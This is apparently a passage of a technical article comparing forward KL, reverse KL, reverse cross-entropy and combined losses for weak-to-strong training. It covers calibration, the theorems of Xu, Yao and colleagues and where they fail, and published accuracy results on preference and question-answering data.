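| Teacher | 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.150 | 0.0552 |
| Forward KL | 0.650 | 0.050 | 0.0056 |
| Reverse KL | 0.667 | 0.033 | 0.0025 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 1 | 0.300 | Infinite |

All three students answer "yes" on both inputs, which is the best possible answer, so they differ only in confidence.

A forward-KL student is calibrated if the teacher's probabilities are right on average within each group, even if every individual label is wrong. For a reverse-KL student to be calibrated, the teacher's log-odds must average to the log-odds of the group's true frequency. The better loss for calibration therefore depends on how the teacher's errors are distributed. The next table shows two teachers for a group with a true probability of 0.9.

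| Teacher's labels | Teacher's errors | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.810 and 0.990 | ±0.09 in probability | 0.900 | 0.954 |
| 0.549 and 0.985 | ±2 in log-odds | 0.767 | 0.900 |

The reverse-KL student becomes overconfident when the teacher's errors cancel in probability, and the forward-KL student becomes underconfident when they cancel in log-odds. Random noise in a network's logits would produce errors that cancel in log-odds, but we would need true labels to find out which kind of error a real teacher makes.

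Most heads do more than sort inputs into groups, but forward KL keeps a weaker form of this property. A softmax head usually has a bias, which acts as a weight on a feature that always equals 1. With this bias, the student's average probability for each class over all inputs equals the teacher's at the training minimum. Reverse KL does not ensure that these averages match. If the teacher's overall class frequencies are right, so are those of a student trained with forward KL, although the student may still be overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others.

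### When averaging log-odds gives more extreme predictions

The curve that converts log-odds to probabilities flattens near 0 and 1. If all the labels are on the same side of 0.5, averaging their log-odds therefore gives a prediction at least as far from 0.5 as averaging their probabilities. For example, labels of 0.90 and 0.99 have an average probability of 0.945, but their average log-odds correspond to a probability of 0.968. The same is true of labels on opposite sides of 0.5 if there are only two and they are weighted equally.

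When three or more labels fall on both sides of 0.5, averaging their log-odds can give a less extreme probability than averaging their probabilities, or even favour the other answer. For example, labels of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.01 have an average probability of 0.603, so a forward-KL student predicts "yes". Their average log-odds correspond to a probability of 0.483, so a reverse-KL student predicts "no". The label of 0.01 has more influence on the log-odds because it is much closer to 0 than the other two are to 1. Reverse KL therefore makes the student more sensitive to a teacher's occasional near-certain errors.

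### Example C

A forward-KL student can be badly calibrated even if its teacher is perfectly calibrated. Example C has eight equally likely inputs in two groups of four. The true probability of "yes" is 0.9 in group 1 and 0.1 in group 2. The teacher outputs 0.7 on three inputs from group 1 and one from group 2, and 0.3 on the other four. The student can distinguish the two groups but not the inputs within them.

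The teacher is calibrated because the true frequency of "yes" is (3 × 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.7 where it outputs 0.7, and 0.3 where it outputs 0.3. But its average label is wrong within each group: 0.6 in group 1, where the true frequency is 0.9, and 0.4 in group 2, where the true frequency is 0.1.

| | Outputs | Accuracy | Calibration error | Excess cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.7 or 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 0.286 |
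| Forward KL | 0.600 and 0.400 | 90% | 0.300 | 0.226 |
| Reverse KL | 0.604 and 0.396 | 90% | 0.296 | 0.221 |
| Reverse cross-entropy, outputs from 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.990 and 0.010 | 90% | 0.090 | 0.144 |
| Reverse cross-entropy, outputs from 0.001 to 0.999 | 0.999 and 0.001 | 90% | 0.099 | 0.367 |

The forward-KL student is right 90% of the time but only 60% confident. The teacher's 70% confidence was appropriate because the teacher often confused the two groups. The student no longer confuses them, but it was trained on labels that reflect the teacher's uncertainty.

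The student's remaining excess cross-entropy is easier to remove than the teacher's because it comes entirely from miscalibration. A small set of true labels would be enough to estimate that the student's outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 should be 0.9 and 0.1, and replacing them would remove the whole excess. Adjusting the teacher's confidence would not help, because all of its excess comes from mixing up the groups.

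Reverse cross-entropy can compensate for underconfidence inherited from the teacher by pushing the student's predictions toward 0 or 1. In Example C, it gives the lowest cross-entropy of all if the student's class allows probabilities only up to 0.99, but a higher cross-entropy than the teacher's if the class allows them up to 0.999. The teacher's labels contain no information about where the student should stop.

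### What "mode-seeking" means for a classifier

Machine-learning researchers often describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mode-covering. The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Forward KL produces a wide curve that covers both peaks, while reverse KL produces a narrow curve on one of them. Xu and colleagues cite mode-seeking as a reason to expect better students from reverse KL.

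If the student can match the teacher exactly, forward and reverse KL have the same unique minimizer, the teacher itself, because KL is zero only when the two distributions are equal. A teacher that outputs 0.6 then produces a student that outputs 0.6 under either loss, so minimizing reverse KL does not make the student commit to the teacher's most probable class. Training may approach this minimum along different paths under the two losses, so students can still differ if training stops early.

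The bell curve in the illustration behaves differently because it cannot have two peaks. A softmax output can represent any strictly positive distribution over the classes on a single input. But the student may be unable to give the right distribution to every input at once, and the two directions of KL give different results only in that case.

Even in that case, reverse KL does not always make the student favour one class. If the teacher outputs 0.9 and 0.1 on two inputs that the student cannot tell apart, the forward-KL and reverse-KL students both output 0.5. With several classes, reverse KL favours classes that no teacher label nearly rules out. Suppose the teacher outputs (0.5, 0.499, 0.001) on one such input and (0.5, 0.001, 0.499) on the other. The forward-KL student outputs (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and the reverse-KL student outputs about (0.918, 0.041, 0.041). Only reverse cross-entropy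 makes an unrestricted student put all its probability on the teacher's top class for each input.

### Student entropy and gain

Xu and colleagues argue that students with lower entropy, and thus higher confidence, are more likely to beat their teachers. They base this on their Corollary 6.1, which rewrites their inequalities for random teachers in terms of cross-entropy. Averaged over teachers, students and inputs,

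CE(g, s) ≤ CE(g, w) − CE(s, w) + H(s) + ε₁

CE(s, g) ≤ CE(w, g) − CE(w, s) + H(s) + ε₂.

The corollary contains no separate benefit from confidence. Lowering the student's entropy H(s) would reduce the right side of both inequalities if everything else stayed fixed, but H(s) cannot change on its own. In the inequality for CE(g, s), the terms −CE(s, w) + H(s) combine into −KL(s‖w), the misfit term from the original theorem. In the other inequality, moving H(s) to the left turns CE(s, g) into KL(s‖g).

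A student that becomes more confident than its teachers has a larger misfit KL(s‖w), but the residual ε₁ may grow faster. The table illustrates this with the earlier example of a single input with a true probability of 0.7 and two equally likely teachers, which output 0.5 and 0.8. Each student in the table always gives the same output, and slopes are measured in log-odds.

| Student's output | Entropy H(s) | Misfit KL(s‖w) | Residual ε₁ | Gain in cross-entropy |
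|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 1.13 | −0.72 |

As the entropy falls, the misfit rises steadily and the gain disappears, but the gain also depends on the true probability. If that were 0.95, the student that outputs 0.9 would have a gain of 0.28, compared with 0.05 for the student that outputs 0.667. Extra confidence helps when the right answers are more certain than the teachers' average prediction, as they are on many benchmarks.

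As support, Xu and colleagues cite a training method from Burns and colleagues that adds a loss term rewarding the student for agreeing with its own preferred answers, which lowers its entropy. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, students trained this way were more accurate than those trained on standard cross-entropy for all six teacher–student pairs on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. On CAI-Harmless, a similar dataset about harmlessness, they were more accurate for only one of six pairs, even though the researchers reported the method's best result over several settings. These figures are accuracies, so they do not show whether the extra confidence was justified.

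Proposition 1 covers ideal students, for which the residuals are zero. If the student equals the dual mean of its possible teachers, its gain in ordinary cross-entropy is the teachers' variance, as before. If the student instead equals their ordinary mean and we measure error by the reverse cross-entropy CE(·, g), the gain is, according to the proposition, strictly smaller than the drop in KL(·‖g). The proof ends with "larger", but its calculation supports "smaller".

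This gain is exactly zero. CE(s, g) is linear in s, so replacing random predictions with their average leaves the average loss unchanged. In the example, KL to the truth falls by 0.0507 and entropy rises by the same amount, from an average of 0.5968 for the teachers to 0.6474 for the student.

Xu and colleagues also suggest that minimizing reverse cross-entropy, CE(s, w), is a natural way to train a student that will be evaluated with ordinary cross-entropy, because CE(s, w) appears in the corresponding inequality. But the misfit in that inequality is CE(s, w) − H(s), and the dual mean minimizes this difference, not CE(s, w) alone. Without the entropy term, a student that cannot distinguish between its possible teachers moves to nearly certain predictions, where ε₁ grows without limit.

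### Bounds on the change in calibration

In *Capabilities and Limitations*, Yao and colleagues try to bound how much a student's calibration can differ from its teacher's. They use the marginal calibration error (MCE), which adds up the calibration errors of all classes. With two classes, it is twice the calibration error in our examples. Their Theorem 2 states that

|MCE(s) − MCE(w)| ≤ 2√(1 − exp(−KL(w‖s))).

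The theorem holds for any student, as do Yao and colleagues' square-root bounds on the gain. They conclude that a student with a small misfit inherits its teacher's calibration, so people should avoid pairing a poorly calibrated teacher with a student that overfits to it.

Example C shows that the theorem is false for this definition. The teacher's MCE is 0 and the forward-KL student's is 0.6, but the misfit KL(w‖s) is 0.062, so the upper bound is 0.49. The violation can be much larger. Suppose a teacher outputs 0.5 on every input in Example C, which is also calibrated, and a student outputs 0.501 in group 1 and 0.499 in group 2. The misfit is about 0.000002 and the upper bound is about 0.003, but the student's MCE is 0.798. If we swap the two models, the student's MCE is 0 and the teacher's is 0.798, which violates the lower bound.

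The proof wrongly treats the frequency of a class among all inputs with the same output as the true probability for each of those inputs. The two differ whenever a model gives the same output to inputs with different true probabilities. A tiny change in the outputs can make them differ between such inputs, which can greatly increase the calibration error.

What the proof does establish is a bound on the distance to the truth, the average over inputs of Σ |sᵢ − gᵢ|. The distances for student and teacher differ by at most the right side of Theorem 2. Since a model's MCE never exceeds its distance to the truth, we can recover an upper bound:

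MCE(s) ≤ teacher's distance to the truth + 2√(1 − exp(−KL(w‖s))).

For misfits below about 1.59, Pinsker's inequality lets us replace the last term with the smaller √(2 KL(w‖s)). In Example C, the teacher's distance to the truth is 0.6, so this replacement gives a bound of 0.95. The student's actual MCE is 0.6. A calibrated teacher can be far from the truth, so its calibration alone does not guarantee a calibrated student.

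### Measurements

Few researchers have measured calibration in weak-to-strong training. Yao and colleagues measured it for GPT-2 and Pythia models on CAI-Harmless, using 4,000 examples each for training the teachers, training the students and testing both. They trained all the students with forward KL.

Larger students tended to have a higher expected calibration error (ECE). As teacher size increased, the students' ECE fell and then rose. Yao and colleagues interpret this U shape as a trade-off between the teacher's calibration and its disagreement with the student. Even if their theorem were true, it would not predict a U shape, because it only limits the difference between the two models.

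When the students trained for more epochs, both the ECE and the accuracy of the larger Pythia models fell, and GPT-2 showed the same trend. Their teachers were well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.049 for Pythia-70M and 0.042 for the smallest GPT-2, so imitating them more closely improved the students' calibration even though it lowered their accuracy.

These experiments do not compare losses, and no published work appears to compare the calibration of forward-KL and reverse-KL students. In ordinary training on true labels, the loss affects calibration. *Generative Cross-Entropy* finds that image classifiers trained with standard cross-entropy and four alternative losses were all overconfident in their most confident predictions. A new loss that divides each example's score by the model's average confidence in that class gave the lowest ECE in five of six settings.

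A weaker model can also help calibrate a stronger one without training it. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models from before post-training as references for their post-trained versions, which are more accurate but overconfident. On the question set MMLU-Redux, post-training raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 65% to 71%, but it also raised the model's ECE from 0.02 to 0.25.

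Their method assumes that the weaker model is calibrated and finds the smallest change to the stronger model's outputs that is consistent with this assumption. For example, suppose the stronger model outputs 0.1 on half of the inputs and 0.7 on the other half, while the calibrated weaker model always outputs 0.5. The true average is then 0.5, so the stronger model's average of 0.4 is too low. Under squared loss, the method changes the stronger model's outputs to 0.2 and 0.8, which lowers the expected squared error by 0.01 whatever the true frequencies in the two halves are.

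The guarantee follows from the same Pythagorean proof as the misfit theorems, with the corrected outputs as the first argument of the divergence. The set of compatible corrections is convex by construction, and it contains the perfectly calibrated correction if the reference is calibrated. The assumption that the reference is calibrated replaces realizability. If the reference is only approximately calibrated, the guarantee weakens by a term proportional to the square root of the reference's calibration error.

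On MMLU-Redux, the correction lowered the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.25 to 0.13 and that of Ministral-3-8B from 0.17 to 0.02, with almost no change in accuracy.

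## Which teacher mistakes the student can override

A student must depart from some of its teacher's labels to improve on them, and every departure raises its training loss. The two directions of KL penalize departures differently, so they make different mistakes easy to correct. Suppose the right answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", and the teacher gives "yes" probability t while the student gives it probability q.

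### The cost of disagreeing

| Teacher's t | Student's q | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 2.09 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 2.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

Reverse KL levels off as the student approaches certainty (at 0.92 for a teacher output of 0.4), so the penalty for overriding an unsure teacher is small. The penalty for overriding a confidently wrong teacher is still large. If the teacher outputs 0.01, forward and reverse KL are both 4.50 at a student output of 0.99, and for a more cautious correction to 0.6, reverse KL is more than twice forward KL.

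With two classes, forward KL is larger than reverse KL when the student is more confident than its teacher, and smaller when the student is less confident. The two are equal when q is t or 1 − t. Confidence here means distance from 0.5 in either direction.

Reverse cross-entropy is linear in the student's probability of "yes", q, so moving the student from a certain "no" to a certain "yes" raises the loss by the teacher's log-odds against "yes". The increase is 0.41 if the teacher's probability of "yes", t, is 0.4, and 4.60 if t is 0.01.

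The training data does not indicate which answers are right, so these penalties apply equally whether the student is right or wrong to disagree with its teacher. They matter only if the student cannot fit every label, because a student that can will copy its teacher under either direction of KL. A head with limited weights may have to fit one label badly to fit many others well, and the penalties then influence which label it fits badly.

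### How hard each label pushes

Training changes the student's log-odds z, which are linear in the weights of the head. The derivative of the loss with respect to z measures how hard a single label pushes:

forward KL: q − t

reverse KL: q(1 − q)(z − logit t)

reverse cross-entropy: −q(1 − q) logit t

Logit t is the log-odds of t. A positive derivative means that training lowers q, which in this example moves the student away from the right answer.

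| Teacher's t | Student's q | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

When the student is undecided, a teacher's confident error produces a gradient more than twice as large under the reverse losses as under the forward ones. The gradient is much smaller when the student is already confident, because the factor q(1 − q) is close to zero. The total penalty for disagreeing with a label of 0.01 is the same in both directions of KL, but reverse KL builds up most of it while the student is still undecided. Under the reverse losses, the outcome can therefore depend on what the student learned first, and an early mistake is as hard to reverse as an early correct prediction.

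### Near-certain errors

The push from one label never exceeds 1 under forward KL. Under the reverse losses it has no upper limit, because the log-odds of t go to minus infinity as t approaches zero. Suppose the student cannot tell apart several inputs whose right answer is "yes", and the teacher gives most of them 0.9 but gets one wrong. The table shows how many labels of 0.9 it takes to offset the wrong label and bring the student back to 0.5.

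| Wrong label | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.23 | 2.09 |
| 0.001 | 1.25 | 3.14 |
| 0.000001 | 1.25 | 6.29 |

Reverse cross-entropy has the same break-even points as reverse KL. Under the reverse losses, a low-confidence teacher error does slightly less damage, but a near-certain one can outweigh several correct labels.

Yao and colleagues recommend reverse KL but warn that it may amplify extreme noise and the teacher's biases, a risk they attribute to mode-seeking. For a classifier, the unbounded influence of near-certain labels explains the noise more directly. Neither direction of KL amplifies a mild, consistent bias. If the teacher outputs 0.4 on every input in a group where the correct label is "yes", the student also outputs 0.4. Only reverse cross-entropy turns this bias into a certain "no".

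Reverse KL had an advantage when Yao and colleagues corrupted labels artificially, but that does not settle how serious the risk is. Burns and colleagues point out that a weak model's errors depend on the input, which makes them much harder to handle than uniform label noise. Unlike random errors, these follow a pattern that the student may be able to learn.

### Labels close to 0.5

Xu and colleagues argue that the gradient of standard cross-entropy vanishes when the teacher is uncertain, while the gradient of reverse cross-entropy does not. They differentiate with respect to the student's probability, so the gradient of reverse cross-entropy is −logit t, where t is the teacher's probability, whatever the student outputs. This gradient does not shrink during training, but it is small from the start if t is close to 0.5.

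When the student is undecided (q = 0.5), the two losses push it almost equally hard. With a label of t = 0.51, both derivatives with respect to z are −0.0100. With t = 0.6, they are −0.100 for cross-entropy and −0.101 for reverse cross-entropy. Cross-entropy stops pushing once q reaches t, while reverse cross-entropy keeps pushing q toward 0 or 1, ever more slowly.

They also differ if the student is not at 0.5. We can split the derivative of cross-entropy into two parts:

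q − t = (q − 0.5) − (t − 0.5).

The first part pulls the student toward 0.5 and does not depend on the teacher's label. Suppose the student outputs 0.7 and the label is 0.51. The pull toward 0.5 is 0.20, and the label contributes −0.01. The derivative of reverse cross-entropy is −0.008, all of which comes from the label. So when labels are uncertain, the part of the cross-entropy gradient that depends on the teacher's answer vanishes, even though the whole gradient may not.

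This fits what Xu and colleagues measured on CAI-Harmless with GPT-2 as the teacher and GPT-2 Medium as the student. Reverse cross-entropy produced smaller gradients than cross-entropy, but their directions varied less between mini-batches. In their smoothing experiments, reverse cross-entropy also moved the weights farther from their starting values than cross-entropy did. A pull toward 0.5 raises the student's outputs when they are below 0.5 and lowers them when they are above it, so successive updates can cancel.

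### Smoothed labels

Proposition 2 of Xu and colleagues formalizes the idea that reverse cross-entropy ignores the teacher's level of confidence. For a binary task, they shrink every label toward 0.5 by a factor α between 0 and 1:

new label = 0.5 + α(old label − 0.5).

According to the proposition, a student that minimizes reverse cross-entropy on the new labels also minimizes it on the old ones.

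The proof treats each label as almost exactly 0 or 1, and for a restricted student it needs this assumption or a similar one. If all labels are equally confident, their log-odds differ only in sign. Shrinking the labels then multiplies every log-odds value by the same positive number, so the ranking of students does not change. If confidence varies, shrinking also changes the labels' relative weights.

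The earlier labels of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 on three indistinguishable inputs are a counterexample to the proposition. Their log-odds sum to −0.20, so the student chooses "no". With α = 0.9, the labels become 0.86, 0.86 and 0.059, whose log-odds sum to 0.86, so the student chooses "yes". The proposition holds for varied soft labels if the student can choose its output on every input separately, because each label stays on its side of 0.5. The proposition fails at α = 0, which its statement includes, because all labels are then 0.5 and every student has the same loss.

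As α approaches zero, the log-odds become proportional to the old label's distance from 0.5. A label of 0.01 then counts only 1.2 times as much as a label of 0.9, instead of 2.1 times, so heavy smoothing removes the outsized influence of near-certain errors.

Xu and colleagues tested the losses with α as low as 0.001, which turns a label of 0.9 into 0.5004. As α fell, students trained on cross-entropy rapidly lost accuracy, while those trained on reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate. The same happened on sentiment, science-question and human-preference data, with Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, and when a larger model taught a smaller one. On the two preference datasets, reverse cross-entropy was also far more robust than reverse KL. The derivative of reverse KL contains the student's log-odds z, which pull the student toward 0.5 as in forward KL.

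The drop under cross-entropy is probably due more to short training than to a bad minimum. For a linear head with unrestricted weights, the exact minimizer on heavily smoothed labels gives the same answers as a least-squares fit to the original labels, so smoothing doesn't remove the information. But it does weaken the signal, which then takes longer to learn, and these students made only one or two passes over the data.

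Smoothing is also easier to overcome than real uncertainty, because it lowers the confidence of every label without changing which answer the label favors. A real teacher that outputs 0.5004 is close to guessing, so its preferred answer is often wrong. The experiment shows that reverse cross-entropy can recover answers from labels that barely favor them, which is useful only if those answers are usually correct.

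### Rewarding the student's own answers

Burns and colleagues proposed a more direct way to help the student depart from its teacher. Their auxiliary confidence loss is

(1 − α) CE(w, s) + α CE(ŝ, s),

where ŝ is the student's current prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and α is now the weight of the added term. Cross-entropy is linear in its first argument, so this amounts to ordinary training on the label (1 − α)w + αŝ, a blend of the teacher's label and the student's own answer.

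Suppose the student currently prefers "yes" on a single input, and we round predictions at 0.5. The blended label is (1 − α)t + α, and the student keeps its answer if this exceeds 0.5. Yao and colleagues also tried a reverse version, which replaces CE(w, s) with CE(s, w) and leaves the added term unchanged. Setting the derivative of this loss to zero gives the corresponding condition, logit t > −2α/(1 − α).

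| Weight α | Standard version keeps "yes" if t is above | Reverse version keeps "yes" if t is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.378 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.119 |

At a weight of 0.2, which Yao and colleagues used, the student can keep nearly the same answers under both versions, but with different confidence. If the teacher gives the student's answer a probability of 0.45, the student settles at 0.56 under the standard version and moves toward certainty under the reverse version. At a weight of 0.5, the standard version lets the student keep its answer however confidently the teacher disagrees, as long as the teacher gives that answer a probability above zero. Neither direction of KL allows this by itself.

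The student's wrong answers get the same protection, so the weight usually starts at zero and rises during training. This lets the student learn from the teacher before it begins to reinforce its own answers. The rounding threshold also varies so that half of each batch rounds to each answer. Otherwise the student could drift toward giving the same answer to every input.

Burns and colleagues found that with this loss, GPT-4 typically recovered nearly 80% of the performance gap on language tasks, up from about half without it. They stress that none of their methods worked in every setting. Yao and colleagues found that the loss modestly helped GPT-2 students on CAI-Harmless, and that the reverse version consistently did better than the standard one.

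### Combining the two cross-entropies

Reverse cross-entropy tolerates hesitant labels, and standard cross-entropy limits the influence of near-certain ones. Xu and colleagues combine the two losses in confidence-adaptive cross-entropy (CACE), which applies reverse cross-entropy to the labels closest to 0.5 and standard cross-entropy to the rest. The user chooses what share of the labels counts as hesitant, and Xu and colleagues tried 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%.

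The gradients suggest why this might help. On a low-confidence label, CACE replaces a pull toward 0.5 with a weak push toward the answer the teacher rates more likely, so the student's output on that input depends mostly on what it has learned from other inputs. On a high-confidence label, the gradient's magnitude stays below 1.

An older alternative is symmetric cross-entropy, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019 for noisy labels. It is a weighted sum of cross-entropy and reverse cross-entropy on every input. The minimum of the sum lies between the minima of the two losses, so the student becomes more confident than its teacher but not certain. With equal weights, a student that can fit the teacher's labels exactly settles at 0.69 for a label of 0.6 and at 0.97 for a label of 0.9. If reverse cross-entropy has ten times the weight, the student settles at 0.92 for the label of 0.6.

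### Accuracy on preference data

Yao and colleagues compared the losses on CAI-Harmless and HH-RLHF. They used six teacher–student pairs from the GPT-2 family and six from the Pythia family, with 4,000 training labels and three random seeds. With the GPT-2 models, reverse KL was more accurate than forward KL in all 12 settings, and reverse cross-entropy matched or exceeded standard cross-entropy in 10. With the Pythia models, the reverse losses did better in only 7 of 12.

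A fair coin lands heads at least 7 times in 12 tosses 39% of the time, so the Pythia result is no evidence of an advantage. Twelve wins out of 12 would be very unlikely by chance if the settings were independent, but they share teachers, students and test data. Yao and colleagues suggest that the Pythia teachers put less noise on the wrong classes, which leaves less for reverse KL to fix. However, these tasks have only two classes, so there is only one wrong class.

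Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger students and more losses. The table gives the test accuracy in percent for the Qwen models.

| Dataset and pair | Cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy | CACE | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI-Harmless, 1.8B → 7B | 96.45 | 95.93 | 96.75 | 96.50 |
| CAI-Harmless, 1.8B → 14B | 96.03 | 94.93 | 96.08 | 95.70 |
| CAI-Harmless, 7B → 14B | 96.48 | 95.75 | 96.58 | 96.13 |
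| HH-RLHF, 1.8B → 7B | 68.45 | 69.08 | 69.20 | 69.25 |
| HH-RLHF, 1.8B → 14B | 66.03 | 67.45 | 69.20 | 68.65 |
| HH-RLHF, 7B → 14B | 67.90 | 69.13 | 69.78 | 70.85 |

With all three Qwen pairs, plain reverse cross-entropy does worse than standard cross-entropy on CAI-Harmless and better on HH-RLHF. The pattern is weaker with the three GPT-2 pairs. On CAI-Harmless, reverse cross-entropy does slightly worse with two of them and better with one, and on HH-RLHF it does better with all three. One possible reason is that the teachers on CAI-Harmless are already accurate, so their low confidence is often justified. HH-RLHF is much harder, and its teachers are wrong far more often.

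A combined loss is best or tied for best in all 12 settings, including the GPT-2 ones, but most of the gains are small. On CAI-Harmless, CACE improves on cross-entropy by 0.05 to 0.90 percentage points. With 4,000 test examples, the sampling error of a single accuracy is about 0.3 points on CAI-Harmless and 0.7 on HH-RLHF. Comparing two losses on the same examples reduces the error, but a difference of 0.05 points is only two examples.

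The combined losses also had more chances to do well, because Xu and colleagues report the best of four settings for CACE and the best of five for symmetric cross-entropy, while each plain loss had only one. If five settings are equally good, the best of five noisy results is on average 1.2 standard deviations above their mean. The number of settings cannot explain the combined losses' whole advantage, because the auxiliary confidence loss had six and never came first in these 12 comparisons. The largest gain, 3.2 points on HH-RLHF, occurs where the 14B student trained on cross-entropy did worse than the 7B student with the same teacher, so CACE may have improved on an unusually poor run.

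### Many classes and other tasks

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 student with AlexNet as its teacher reached 44.7% accuracy when trained with plain reverse cross-entropy and 61.7% with standard cross-entropy. For a ViT-B/8 student, the accuracies were 54.6% and 66.7%. CACE equalled standard cross-entropy with ResNet-50 and reached 70.0% with ViT-B/8.

The gradient is part of the explanation. Under reverse cross-entropy, the push toward a class is multiplied by the student's own probability of that class, which is 0.001 for a student that starts out undecided between 1,000 classes. If the teacher gives one class 0.5 and divides the rest evenly, the push toward that class is 0.007 under reverse cross-entropy and 0.499 under standard cross-entropy. With two classes, the pushes are almost equal, so the problem doesn't show up in binary tests. Reverse KL has the same slow start,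 yet Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained good ImageNet students with it, so the starting gradient cannot be the only cause.

The most useful check on reverse KL comes from an independent group, Lang, Huang and Li (2025). In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they trained a Qwen-14B student on three binary question-answering tasks. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Teacher and task | Teacher | Cross-entropy | Reverse KL | Auxiliary confidence loss | Selective labels |
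|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 78.5 | 82.2 | 83.3 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 66.3 | 62.2 | 68.6 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 74.1 | 73.4 | 75.1 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 89.5 | 90.6 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.6 | 82.5 | 83.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 82.5 | 81.3 | 83.9 |

Reverse KL beats cross-entropy in all six cases, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. Lang and colleagues give no error bars, so the smallest differences are weak evidence, but the consistent direction agrees with the GPT-2 results of Yao and colleagues. The auxiliary confidence loss is less predictable because it reinforces the student's own answers, which helps only if those answers are good. With the GPT-2 teacher, it beats reverse KL by a wide margin on SciQ, but on BoolQ it leaves the student less accurate than the teacher.

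Most of the gap to a student trained on true labels remains. With the GPT-2 teacher on SciQ, reverse KL recovers 48% of the gap and cross-entropy recovers 46%. On BoolQ, they recover 6% and 4%.

### Choosing labels instead of losses

The last column of the table shows the accuracy of Lang and colleagues' own method, which is the highest in all six cases. They train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly, using true labels from a different dataset. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student's own answer replaces the teacher's label. Otherwise, they blend the teacher's label with those of similar questions. Unlike the losses above, this method uses evidence about the student's competence to decide where to override the teacher.

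In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) also select labels instead of changing the loss, using newer models. They train a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether its answer is correct, then train the student only on the highest-scoring answers. They object to selecting answers by the teacher's stated confidence because this often means trusting confident errors and distrusting correct but uncertain answers. The same objection applies to reverse KL and CACE, which also rely on the teacher's confidence.

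In one test, a Qwen3-14B student learned from the answers of a Qwen3-0.6B teacher, which averaged 52.6% accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The student reached 86.0% accuracy when trained on a random selection of the teacher's answers and 85.7% when trained on the most confident ones. With the trained filter it reached 87.1%, about the same as the 87.0% from true labels. The filter requires true labels from a related dataset, and it works much worse if the task format changes.

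These experiments do not show which loss is best for current models. The largest students in the published comparisons of forward and reverse losses appear to be 14B models from the first Qwen generation, released in 2023. Apparently, no one has tested whether reverse KL still helps after a filter has removed most of the wrong labels. A good filter would remove many of the confident errors to which reverse KL is most vulnerable. All available teachers share some of these errors, so averaging their predictions would not remove them.
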